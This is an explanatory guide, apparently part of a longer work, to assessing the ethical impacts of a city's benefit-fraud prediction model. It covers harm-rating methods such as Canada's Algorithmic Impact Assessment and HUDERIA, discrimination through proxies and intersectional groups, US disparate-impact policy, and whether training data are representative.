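| Criterion | Claimant with savings | Claimant without savings |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Serious: temporary stress and loss of dignity | Critical: debt or eviction can do lasting damage |
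| Parties | The claimant | The claimant, children and landlord |
| Timescale | Short-term | Long-term |
| Remediability | Medium: arrears make up most of the loss | Low: arrears do not bring back a lost home |

Likelihood is harder to rate because it can be measured for the whole city or for one person. The harm is very likely to happen to somebody in the city within a year, but unlikely to happen to any particular claimant. The city records both ratings and uses the first, because it is deciding whether to run the whole system. If it used the second, almost any harm would look improbable in a population of 100,000.

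To limit harm, the city decides to continue payments until an investigator has found evidence of fraud. It will stop using the model immediately if a fault causes payments to end without a caseworker's decision, or if anyone loses their home after a wrongful flag. If investigators clear a claimant whose payments were suspended, the city will pay the arrears within three working days and find out what went wrong within a month. The head of benefits can stop the system without waiting for a committee.

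### Canada's points system

Canada's federal government rates impacts with a points-based questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which produces one score for a whole system. Departments must complete it at the start of designing an automated decision system and again before launch, and publish the final results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only assist an officer, so the requirement applies even when an official makes the final decision. Cities are not covered by the requirement, but anyone may reuse the questionnaire.

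The 28 May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. An earlier version had 51 and 34.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** |
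| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation areas** | **41** | **77** |

The points from the risk areas make up the raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, which means at least 62 of 77, it deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines which of four impact levels the system receives.

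The impact level determines many of the department's duties. The table lists some of these duties from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government has since amended the directive, so a department should check the current text.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Outside review | Who makes the final decision | Approval |
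|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | None | System or human | None |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | At least one expert | System or human | None |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | At least one expert | Human | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts | Human | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

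Publication of the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal can replace the expert review.

In this method, a wrongful suspension affects the answers to several questions rather than receiving its own rating. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of these questions. The city would probably answer that the effects are difficult to reverse and that some may last for months or longer. It would rate the impacts on economic interests and on equality and dignity as high. Another question concerns people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, such as the honest claimant, and the city would answer "very high".

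Suppose, for illustration, that these and the other answers about impact score 40 of the 52 points, and the remaining areas score 48. The raw score is 88, or 52%, which puts the model at Level III. If the city earns 62 mitigation points, the model's score falls to 74.8, or 44%, which puts it at Level II. A human no longer has to make the final decision, although the harm to a wrongly suspended claimant may be as bad as before. The mitigation points might come from measures such as audit trails and privacy safeguards, which do little to help a claimant who cannot pay the rent.

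The impact area accounts for only 31% of the risk points, slightly less than the data area, so a system with the maximum score for impact and no points elsewhere would be at Level II, "moderate impact". Few real systems would score like that, because a system that makes decisions with grave effects usually uses personal data and gets points in other areas too. Still, the level partly measures how complicated or sensitive a project is, so it is a poor guide to how badly the system could hurt someone.

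The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know the answer to a question, which is harder to defend. If the city's provider refused to answer risk questions worth five points, the raw score would fall from 88 to 83, or 49%, and the model would be at Level II even without any mitigation. A buyer that uses this questionnaire should instead give an unknown risk the highest score, which would also encourage providers to answer.

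### How departments have used it

The duty took effect in 2019, but the government team that oversees the questionnaire calls it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The immigration department (IRCC) reported in *CIMM* (2023) that it had published more assessments than any other department and had a perfect score for compliance with the directive in a government management review. This is evidence that the department followed the procedure, but it does not show that the impact levels matched the harm its systems could do.

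One published assessment concerns a machine-learning system that helps manage the workload of benefit claims. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give it a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and Level I. At that level, the department needed no peer review and did not have to notify claimants. The low level may be reasonable for a tool that organises officers' work. Officers can also review a file again when a client asks about it, although clients who do not know about the system have less reason to ask.

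Departments complete the questionnaire themselves, so the reliability of the scores depends on their answers. The quality of those answers has also been a concern within the government. In a consultation on the directive's third review, stakeholders asked the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat to make the questions more user-friendly, improve the assessments and make them easier to find, and examine whether the existing requirements work. The Secretariat later produced a guide to improve the "consistency and quality" of answers, according to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

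### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, has a voluntary method called HUDERIA for assessing AI systems' effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its criteria are scale, scope, reversibility and probability, which are nearly the same as UNESCO's. An early draft included a mechanism for combining scale, scope and likelihood. The final text, in *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), leaves authorities or project teams to choose between a formula, a matrix, written rules and plain judgement.

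The Council of Europe suggests that assessors take account of grave harm to a few people as well as slight harm to many. It also defines a group's exposure as the proportion of its members whom the system harms, which is a useful measure for the city. Suppose the model flags the same share of groups A and B, and caseworkers suspend payments as often as in the past. Of every 1,000 investigations, 700 concern group A and lead to 140 suspensions, and 300 concern group B and lead to 120. Group A has more suspensions in total, but group B's exposure is higher because its members are twice as likely to lose their payments.

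HUDERIA also includes "zero questions", which help a team decide whether to use the system at all. They include whether an existing process would solve the problem better and whether the system's effects would be equitable across groups. In this initial decision, the team weighs benefits against risks and considers whether the use is incompatible with human rights. If the use is incompatible, the team can reject the system without calculating how much money it would save.

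### The argument over scoring

The main argument for points is that a score can trigger requirements. Under UNESCO's method, the city could rate a harm as critical, describe it carefully and still buy the model unchanged. A Canadian department with a Level III system must leave the final decision to a human, even if its managers disagree. Fixed questions also let outsiders compare many systems, which is very hard to do with long written assessments.

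But the levels are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. Suppose the city numbers gravity and likelihood from 1 to 4 and multiplies the two. A critical harm with high likelihood scores 3 × 3 = 9, and a catastrophic harm with medium likelihood scores 4 × 2 = 8, so the critical harm takes priority. If the city instead numbers the gravity levels 1, 2, 4 and 8, their order stays the same, but the scores become 12 and 16, so the catastrophic harm takes priority. The descriptions of the levels don't make either numbering more correct than the other.

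Adding points, as Canada does, avoids multiplication but still treats a point for sensitive data as equal to a point for damage to someone's health. One could defend the points as a policy choice rather than a measure of harm. The government publishes the maximum for each area, and anyone who thinks impact should count for more than data can argue for it. This is a good defence of using points to assign duties, but it does not justify treating a system with 80 points as twice as harmful as one with 40.

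Raters also disagree. UNESCO acknowledges that severity depends on stakeholders' perspectives and on the "arbitrary judgement" of project teams, and Ferrigno and colleagues note that different people see the same AI risk differently. The city's fraud manager might rate a six-week suspension as moderate, while the claimants' advice service rates it as critical. If the city averaged their ratings, it would record "serious", which neither believes. It is better for them to rate the harm separately, compare their reasons and record any remaining disagreement. Clearer instructions make ratings more consistent, but a team without claimants' experience could still repeatedly misjudge severity.

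Averages can also hide severe harm to a small group. In the city's figures, 26% of all investigations lead to a suspension, but the rate is 20% for group A and 40% for group B. The usual solution is to rate each group separately and use the worst rating. This protects small groups, but a strict version of the rule would give almost every public system the top rating, because it could do catastrophic harm to somebody in some imaginable case, so the team still has to judge which cases are credible.

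A more basic objection is that a number may measure the wrong thing. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a face recognition system whose accuracy is allowed to differ by no more than 10% between young Black women and older white men. This limit is easy to check, but it does not measure the distress of people whom the system repeatedly fails to recognise, or the money they lose. For conflicts between rights, Ferrigno and colleagues propose qualitative reasoning, in which assessors weigh the competing interests by proportionality and revise their conclusion when new facts undermine it. This suits harms such as a loss of dignity, but an argument about proportionality is harder to check than a sum, and a city that wants to buy the system can write a persuasive one.

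The city therefore keeps the written ratings and adds a fixed rule. If a harm is critical or catastrophic for any group, and its remediability is low or very low, the city must have a working measure against it before signing the contract, whatever the harm's other ratings. The city ranks the other harms by likelihood and treats a harm of unknown likelihood as likely until it learns more. The rule could delay a useful purchase because of a rare event, but here the measure is fairly cheap, since most of the people whose payments continue would have received the money later anyway. Suspending payments to claimants without savings goes to the top of the list, ahead of the more common nuisance of having to send the same documents twice.

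## Protected attributes, proxies and discrimination

The city has so far compared its claimants by ethnic origin and by whether they have savings. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, ethnic origin, age or disability, on the basis of which law or policy forbids discrimination. Discrimination laws generally cover ethnic origin, but few cover a lack of savings. Assessors compare the groups defined by their list of attributes, so they can easily miss a disadvantage to a group that is not on it.

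### Which attributes the lists cover

UNESCO lists attributes for teams to consider when they test a system. TR 24368, which the Bureau of Indian Standards publishes in full, has a different list, with the same attributes as Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. All three lists are open-ended. The United States has no single federal list because Congress passed separate laws for different areas of life. Financial Services Perspectives lists the attributes in the Fair Housing Act of 1968. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* each give part of the list in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which also protects people whose income comes from public assistance.

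| List | Where it applies | Attributes | Notable omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's testing questions | Any AI system | Race, colour, descent, gender, age, language, religion, political opinion, national, ethnic or social origin, economic or social condition of birth, disability | Sexual orientation, present poverty |
| TR 24368 | Any AI system | Race, colour, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, genetic features, ethnic or social origin, birth, property, language, religion or belief, opinions of any kind, membership of a national minority | Gender identity, family status |
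| EU Charter, Article 21 | EU bodies, and member states when they apply EU law | Same as TR 24368, with a separate paragraph on nationality | Same as TR 24368 |
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | US employment | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Language, poverty; also age and disability, which other employment laws cover |
| Fair Housing Act | US housing | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, familial status, disability | Age, language, poverty |
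| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | US lending | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, marital status, age, income from public assistance | Disability, language |

UNESCO's list of attributes to test omits sexual orientation, although its question about the project team's diversity includes it. A team that tests only the attributes listed in the fairness chapter could overlook it, so combining the two lists is safer.

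The Charter's long list of attributes does not guarantee strong protection, because the EU's detailed rules on equal treatment are in directives that cover fewer attributes, some of them only in certain areas of life. The directive on racial and ethnic origin applies to social protection, including benefits, but the one on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation applies only to work. National laws often go further, so the city needs advice on its own country's law.

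Poverty is the most important omission for the city. UNESCO's wording covers people born poor, and "property" in the Charter might cover people who own little, but neither clearly protects a claimant who cannot get through six weeks without money. UNESCO partly makes up for this by asking separately whether people in a precarious economic situation can use the system. Comparing claimants with each other will not help much, because nearly all of them are poor. If the city searched benefit claims for fraud but never checked what wealthy residents declare for local taxes, its claim records would not reveal this difference in treatment. The city therefore adds lack of savings to its list and notes in the proportionality screening how it pursues other money it is owed.

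### When a difference becomes discrimination

TR 24368 distinguishes bias, a systematic difference in treatment, from unfairness. It counts predictions as well as decisions as treatment. The model may flag people with irregular earnings more often than people on a state pension, because the city already knows exactly what the pension pays. That is a bias, but probably a fair one. If the city stops payments to everyone the model flags and gives no reasons, that is unfair but not biased, because it treats all groups equally badly.

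A note in the Bureau of Indian Standards' text states that ideas of fairness vary between cultures, generations, places and political opinions. The document calls for both equality and equity from organisations, and the two can conflict. It defines equality as being equal, especially in status, rights or opportunities, and equity as the practice of removing avoidable differences between groups. Sending everyone the same letter is equal treatment in a narrow sense, while translating it for those who need it is closer to equity.

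Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. A model that added ten points to the fraud-risk score of everyone in group B would be a clear case. The provider could not defend it by pointing out that past investigators had found more fraud in group B.

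Indirect discrimination occurs, with or without intent, when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving it. The city's ten-day deadline for documents is neutral on paper, but it leads to suspensions twice as often in group B as in group A. Its aim, to get documents quickly and avoid paying false claims, is legitimate. The deadline is appropriate if suspensions bring in documents sooner, which the city can check in its files. It is probably not necessary, because translated letters or a longer deadline would get the same documents from people who could not read the request. The deadline is therefore likely to be indirect discrimination, although a difference of the same size would be lawful if the rule behind it were justified.

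American law calls the two kinds disparate treatment and disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The employer required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test, neither of which had much to do with performance in the job, and both requirements had a disparate impact on Black applicants and employees. The court held that the lack of discriminatory intent did not save them. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes the three steps of such a claim today:

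1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Although the worker has to find the alternative in court, the organisation should look for one during an impact assessment because it has the data. This is easier with models than with most other practices, because a provider can train several versions on the same records, and versions that find about the same amount of fraud may flag quite different people.

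### US federal policy since 2025

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the rules against disparate impact. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 set a policy of ending disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Federal Register, 2025). In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the employment commission's approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional.

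The opinion's main argument is that employers who fear liability start to make decisions by race. It cites New Haven's fire department, which discarded promotion exam results because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that this was itself unlawful discrimination. The opinion would let employers use any practice that rationally serves a valid business purpose. According to the Justice Department's summary, people bringing a claim would have to show that a specific practice caused the unequal outcomes and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal outcomes.

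Burrows (2026), a former chair of the employment commission, takes the opposite view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Disparate-impact law makes the employer show that the tool measures what the job requires. The opinion treats unequal outcomes mainly as a sign of likely intent, which suits AI badly because a model has no intent and an employer that buys one may know nothing about how it ranks people. Almost any model that predicts job performance slightly better than chance could pass a test of rationality. The opinion's objection to race-based decisions is more persuasive against separate pass marks for each race than against dropping an input that does not predict performance. However, the opinion also treats neutral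 changes as discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance.

The effect of the new policy varies by area:

- *Employment.* The employment commission rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old on 30 June, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). It has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. But the legal opinion does not change Title VII, and workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves, as Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, explains.
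- *Housing.* In January 2026 the housing department proposed removing its disparate-impact rules. Private claims do not depend on those rules, because the Supreme Court held by 5 to 4 in 2015 that people can bring them under the Fair Housing Act, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026) recounts. Without the rules, such claims could become more complicated, according to Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*.
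- *Lending.* The consumer finance regulator removed disparate impact from its credit rules, a change scheduled for 21 July 2026, according to CUNA Strategic Services' *The Federal Government Has Rolled Back Fair Lending Enforcement*. Under the new rules, lenders face claims only where there is evidence of intentional bias, such as emails, Bloomberg Government reports. American Banker notes that California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict rules of their own.
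- *Programmes with federal funding.* Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in these programmes. The Justice Department ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI rules in December 2025. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) followed in June, and the education department in July, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports. The health department has done so too, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

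In guidance issued on 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that they will continue to enforce them, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026).

The largest gap is in federally funded programmes, which include many benefits. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce Title VI rules on disparate impact, so people depended on federal agencies to enforce them, and those agencies are now repealing the rules. If the city were American, a claimant in group B might have no federal claim over the ten-day deadline without evidence of intent to discriminate, and would have to rely on state law. The harm would be the same, so an ethical impact assessment should still report it.

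### Leaving the attribute out

A provider may tell the city that its model cannot discriminate by ethnic origin because the model does not receive ethnic origin as an input and so cannot use it.

The claim that the model never receives the protected attribute is often true, but the city should check it. The caseworkers' notes that one product reads, for example, may contain a claimant's ethnic origin. Even when the claim is true, it is a mistake to conclude that the model cannot use information about the attribute, because other columns may contain it. A variable that carries such information is called a proxy.

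Suppose 25,000 of the city's claimants live in its northern district, and 20,000 of them belong to group B. Past investigators spent most of their time there, so the training data contain more recorded fraud from the north. One bidder's model learns to flag 6% of claimants in the north and 2% elsewhere.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern district | 5,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |
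| Rest of the city | 65,000 | 10,000 | 75,000 |
| Flagged claimants | 1,600 | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Share of the group flagged | 2.3% | 4.7% | 3.0% |

The model has no data on ethnic origin, yet it flags group B about twice as often. It treats people from the same district alike, whatever their group, but most of group B lives in the district it treats worse.

Language can also act as a proxy. Suppose 12,000 claimants used a translated form, and 11,400 of them, or 95%, belong to group B. Only 80% of claimants with a northern postcode belong to group B, but the postcode covers two-thirds of the group, while the form covers 38%. A model with both inputs can distinguish the groups better than a model with only one. The UNESCO, TR 24368 and Charter lists also include language as a protected attribute in its own right.

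Even if the inputs contained no proxies, the provider's conclusion would not follow, because indirect discrimination depends on a rule's effect, not on what its author knew. Using a proxy in place of a protected attribute may still be direct discrimination. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), an electricity company had put meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had chosen the district because of its residents' ethnic origin.

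Leaving the attribute out of the model still prevents the crudest kind of discrimination, and a buyer can easily verify that it was left out. But the city needs the attribute in the records used for testing to find out how the model affects each group.

### Testing for proxies

The standard way to find proxies is to try to predict the protected attribute from the model's other inputs. The city could do this as follows:

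1. It takes a sample of claims for which it knows the claimant's group. It needs a legal basis for using such sensitive data.
2. It trains a separate test model with the fraud model's inputs as features and the claimant's group as the label. The test model should be at least as flexible as the fraud model, or it may miss patterns that the fraud model can use.
3. It runs the test model on claims kept out of training and measures how well it distinguishes the groups.
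4. It removes inputs one at a time, and then in related sets, and retrains the test model to see how much worse it becomes.
5. It checks whether the fraud model actually relies on the proxies, for example by swapping postcodes at random between claims and counting how many flags change in each group.

Accuracy is a poor measure for step 3, because a test model that always guessed group A would be right 70% of the time without having learned anything. A better measure is how often the test model gives a random claimant from group B a higher score than a random claimant from group A, counting ties as half. A result of 50% means the test model found no information about the group, and 100% means it always distinguishes the two. A test model that uses only whether a claimant lives in the northern district already reaches about 80%.

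Step 4 removes inputs in sets because some of them are related. If the city drops only the postcode, the landlord's name or the children's school may carry nearly the same information, and the result will hardly change. On privacy, UNESCO similarly points out that someone can deduce sensitive information by linking attributes that are not sensitive by themselves.

A low result is weaker evidence than a high one, because the sample may be too small or the test model too simple. A high result shows that the fraud model could distinguish the groups, but not that it does, which is why the city needs step 5. The test model can also be used to guess people's ethnic origin, so the city should restrict access to it and delete it afterwards.

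Buyers should not assume that a provider's software runs these checks. In *Designing for Ethical AI*, a doctoral thesis in business administration, Narayanan (2025) examined eight tools that automate model building and used them on hiring data. Most gave users little help finding proxy variables. The thesis covers only hiring, but the same kind of software can build a fraud model.

### Deciding which proxies to remove

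Removing every proxy could leave the city with a useless model. Household size, for example, may differ between groups A and B, but it also determines how much benefit a family should receive. Without it, the model could not detect a claim for too many children and would flag more honest people, including people in group B. If the records show more fraud in one group, a perfect prediction of recorded fraud would also carry information about the group, whatever inputs the model used.

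The legal test for indirect discrimination is a good way to choose. For each strong proxy, the city asks what the input contributes to the legitimate aim and whether another input could contribute as much while causing less disadvantage. The provider says it uses postcodes to check whether a claimed rent is plausible. The city asks it to replace the postcode with the difference between the claimed rent and the average local rent. If the new version finds nearly as much fraud and flags the groups more equally, the postcode is hard to justify. If it finds much less, the city has to ask why, because the postcode may only reflect where investigators used to look.

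Language is an easier case. People who struggle with a form make more mistakes, so the form's language may well predict overpayments, but an honest mistake is not fraud. The city removes language from the model but keeps it in the claim record so that caseworkers can send letters people can read.

### Harms that flags do not show

The comparisons so far have concerned allocation, meaning who gets money or is investigated. An AI system can also produce demeaning content or have a design that some people cannot use. UNESCO's example of demeaning content is a translation system that misgenders people. In the city's product, a summary for caseworkers could describe a claimant's behaviour as typical of an ethnic group, which could insult the claimant even if no payment stops. On design, UNESCO asks whether a system works with screen readers and uses colours that colour-blind people can distinguish.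 The city might find that its website for uploading documents works badly on the old phones that many claimants use.

Researchers have given these harms unequal attention. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical AI from 257 articles and classified them by the main harm they address. Of these, 198 address unfair allocation and 104 address representational harm, which includes demeaning content. Only 53 address systems that work worse for some groups, the category closest to inaccessible design, and only five of those examine how people interact with the system. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. Their collection of articles ended in February 2024, so newer measures may fill some of these gaps. Meanwhile, the city has someone read a sample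 of the summaries and asks claimants, including disabled claimants, to try the website before launch.

### Intersectional groups

An intersectional group is one defined by two or more protected attributes together, such as older women of a given ethnic origin. Comparing one attribute at a time can hide a disadvantage to such a group completely. Suppose men and women each make up half of groups A and B, and another bidder's model produces these results:

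| | Claimants | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in group A | 35,000 | 1,260 | 3.6% |
| Women in group A | 35,000 | 840 | 2.4% |
| Men in group B | 15,000 | 240 | 1.6% |
| Women in group B | 15,000 | 660 | 4.4% |

The model flags 3% of group A and 3% of group B. It also flags 3% of men and 3% of women. A team that checked ethnic origin and sex separately would find no difference, although a woman in group B is almost three times as likely to be flagged as a man in the same group.

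The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality in 1989. One of her examples was a lawsuit by Black women against General Motors, which had laid off its most recent recruits first. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, so they had little seniority and lost their jobs. The court would not consider race and sex together, and it rejected the claim of sex discrimination because the company had employed women for years, although those women were white. In *Parris* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice similarly declined to find discrimination on the combined grounds of age and sexual orientation where there was none on either ground alone. An assessment that follows this case law and tests one attribute at a time could therefore miss discrimination against groups defined by a combination of attributes.

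UNESCO asks teams to specify whether they tested combined groups, but does not tell them which combinations to choose. Two sexes, two ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status make 32 groups, some of them very small. The city starts with combinations that claimants and the advice service have raised concerns about, such as older women in group B who cannot read the letters, and then searches the rest for large differences.

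## Whether the training data are representative

To compare groups, the city needs enough reliable records of each, and the provider needs them to train its model. The city supplies a file of 10,000 past investigations, of which 5,500 concern claimants in group A and 4,500 concern claimants in group B. Officials and suppliers usually ask whether such a file is "representative", but the word has several meanings, and a file can be representative in one sense and badly unrepresentative in another.

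### Four meanings of the word

Calling data representative leaves open the target population, the attributes that matter and the way to measure a match, as Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) point out. They quote an OECD definition according to which there is some confusion about the term. A sample may count as representative because it was selected by a method that gives every possible sample an equal chance, or because it looks typical in certain characteristics. Only the equal-chance method protects against differences that nobody thought to check. The city's file lacks this protection because caseworkers chose whom to investigate.

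For an impact assessment, it helps to separate four meanings:

- *The data mirror the population.* Each group's share of the records equals its share of the people. Group B makes up 30% of the claimants but 45% of the file, so the file fails this test.
- *The data cover every group.* Each group has enough records for a model to learn from and for testers to use, whatever its share of the population. Mirroring does not guarantee this. If 500 claimants belong to a small minority, 50 records would mirror them exactly, and 50 is very few.
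- *The data match the conditions of use.* The records come from the same kinds of claims, forms, rules and economic conditions that the model will meet.
- *The labels mean the same thing for every group.* If caseworkers record an honest mistake as fraud more often in one group, the records of the two groups are not comparable, however many there are.

Technical works often use one of these meanings without mentioning the others. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) proposes that data for embedded systems must capture how the system should behave in operation, and that developers must justify any difference and assess its effect on learning. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (2024) divides representativeness into variety, depth of data (which includes coverage) and balance between the outcomes to be predicted. A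 medical dataset could meet all of these criteria even if its proportions were quite unlike those of the patients.

### UNESCO's questions about data

UNESCO combines two meanings of "representative" in question 6.2.2.1.2. The project team must state whether the data are "well-balanced" and whether they "reflect the diversity of the targeted end-user population". If balance means equal numbers, the city's file would need 5,000 records from each group, but if reflecting diversity means matching the population, it would need 7,000 from A and 3,000 from B. A file can do both only if the groups are the same size in the population. The city's file is split 55 to 45, which is nearly balanced but far from proportional, so a supplier could truthfully answer yes to the first half of the question and no to the second.

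A looser reading avoids the conflict. "Diversity" might only require that every group appears, and "well-balanced" might refer to the mix of fraud and non-fraud cases. But a bidder can then choose whichever reading suits its data. The city therefore replaces the question with two others, about each group's share of the records and the number of records from each group.

The words "end-user population" are a bigger problem, because the end users of a fraud model are caseworkers, and the training data don't need to reflect the diversity of caseworkers. TR 24368 instead refers to the "affected population", which here means the claimants. UNESCO does cover the claimants in question 6.2.3.3, which is about the segment of the population to which the system will be applied and whether that segment is particularly marginalised. The city uses its answer to that question as the reference for the data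 questions.

UNESCO's other data questions are clearer. UNESCO asks whether the team has analysed the data for societal and historical biases, and whether it foresees differences between the training data and the data the system will process that could lead to discriminatory results. It also asks whether the team has a process for documenting how to resolve data quality problems, and whether designers and developers have learned about the biases they can introduce. UNESCO gives no method for answering these questions, but the one about differences between training and live data is precise enough to test.

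### The AI Act and the ISO/IEC 5259 series

Article 10(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of their intended purpose. (Providers use validation data to choose between versions of a model during development.) The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the people or groups on whom the systems are meant to be used. Datasets may meet these conditions individually or in combination. Under Article 10(4), the data must also take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the intended purpose requires.

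Article 10(3) is worded less strictly than an earlier draft, which *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) quotes as "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". No large dataset could have met that standard, because all of them contain errors. But the Act does not define "sufficiently", so the city could not use Article 10(3) alone to reject a file in which group B had a representation of 45%, or of 10%. It can ask the provider to explain why the composition suits the purpose.

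The duty in Article 10 falls on the provider. Under Article 26(4), a deployer that controls the input data must also ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. This will matter for a city that feeds its own claim records into the model. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), a study of the problems practitioners have with data quality rules, lists the provisions on statistical properties alongside those in Article 10(2) on finding and reducing bias. These are separate duties, so a provider whose data have the right statistical properties must still look for bias.

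The obvious source of measurements is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), part 2 of the 5259 series. It defines the target population as the population "to which inferences are to be made", which avoids UNESCO's confusion between users and affected people. It also treats balance, diversity, representativeness and similarity as separate characteristics. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) describes balance as the distribution of entities or their attributes within a dataset, and similarity as the resemblance between data points. Both can be measured without knowing anything about the population outside the dataset.

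The standard is less useful when the city tries to calculate something. In *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) examined which of the standard's measures a computer can apply. They class its only measure of representativeness, a ratio, among those that need an expert's judgement and can't be automated. The six measures of balance concern images, such as their brightness, resolution and the boxes drawn around objects, so they offer little for a table of benefit claims.

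Jung and colleagues automated a measure that compares the distribution of values in a column with a reference distribution. ISO/IEC classifies it as a measure of consistency, but the city can use it to compare groups. The score is 1 minus the distance between the distributions. If the distance is calculated as half the sum of the absolute differences between shares, the city's file has a distance of 0.15 and a score of 0.85.

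That figure is hard to interpret on its own because it does not show which group has too many records and has no natural pass mark. When Jung and colleagues split 1,000 hospital records at random into five parts and compared each part with the rest, the average score was 0.876, before they added any errors. Columns with many different values and few records will differ by chance, so a threshold of 0.9 would have failed that file even though all the parts came from the same data.

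ETSI's *Data Solutions (DATA); Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), from a European standards body for telecommunications, gives simpler formulas. Its coverage score is the number of required categories present in the data, divided by the number required. The city's file contains both ethnic groups, so its coverage is 100%, and it would still be 100% if group B had only one record. ETSI's definition of coverage also requires that no segment be underrepresented, but the formula cannot detect this. Its "representation bias" score is also misleading, because it divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by another's and does not measure each group's share of the data. A city that receives either score from a bidder should ask for the counts behind it.

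### Comparing the file with the claimants

The city first chooses a reference population, since every later figure depends on it. Suppose group B makes up 20% of the city's residents, 30% of current benefit recipients and 36% of new claims. Most residents will never be scored, so they are the wrong reference. Current recipients are the right reference for checking the whole caseload, while new claims are better for predicting next year's caseload. The city uses the 100,000 recipients and repeats the calculation for new claims.

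The representation ratio is a group's share of the dataset divided by its share of the reference population:

- Group A: 0.55 / 0.70 = 0.79
- Group B: 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.5

A ratio of 1 means that a group's share of the file equals its share of the reference population. With new claims as the reference, group B's ratio would be 0.45 / 0.36 = 1.25. A supplier could make the same file look more representative by changing the reference, so the city should choose the reference before it sees any results.

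If each record concerns a different claimant, investigators examined 15% of group B (4,500 of 30,000) and 7.9% of group A (5,500 of 70,000). The ratio of 1.5 thus reflects how investigators worked, not a decision to collect more data on a smaller group.

A goodness-of-fit test estimates whether a gap this large could be due to chance. The usual version, the chi-square test, works as follows:

1. Calculate the number of records each group would have if the file mirrored the population. Here that is 7,000 for A and 3,000 for B.
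2. For each group, subtract the expected number from the actual number, square the result and divide by the expected number. This gives 1,500² / 7,000 = 321 for A and 1,500² / 3,000 = 750 for B.
3. Add the results, which gives 1,071.
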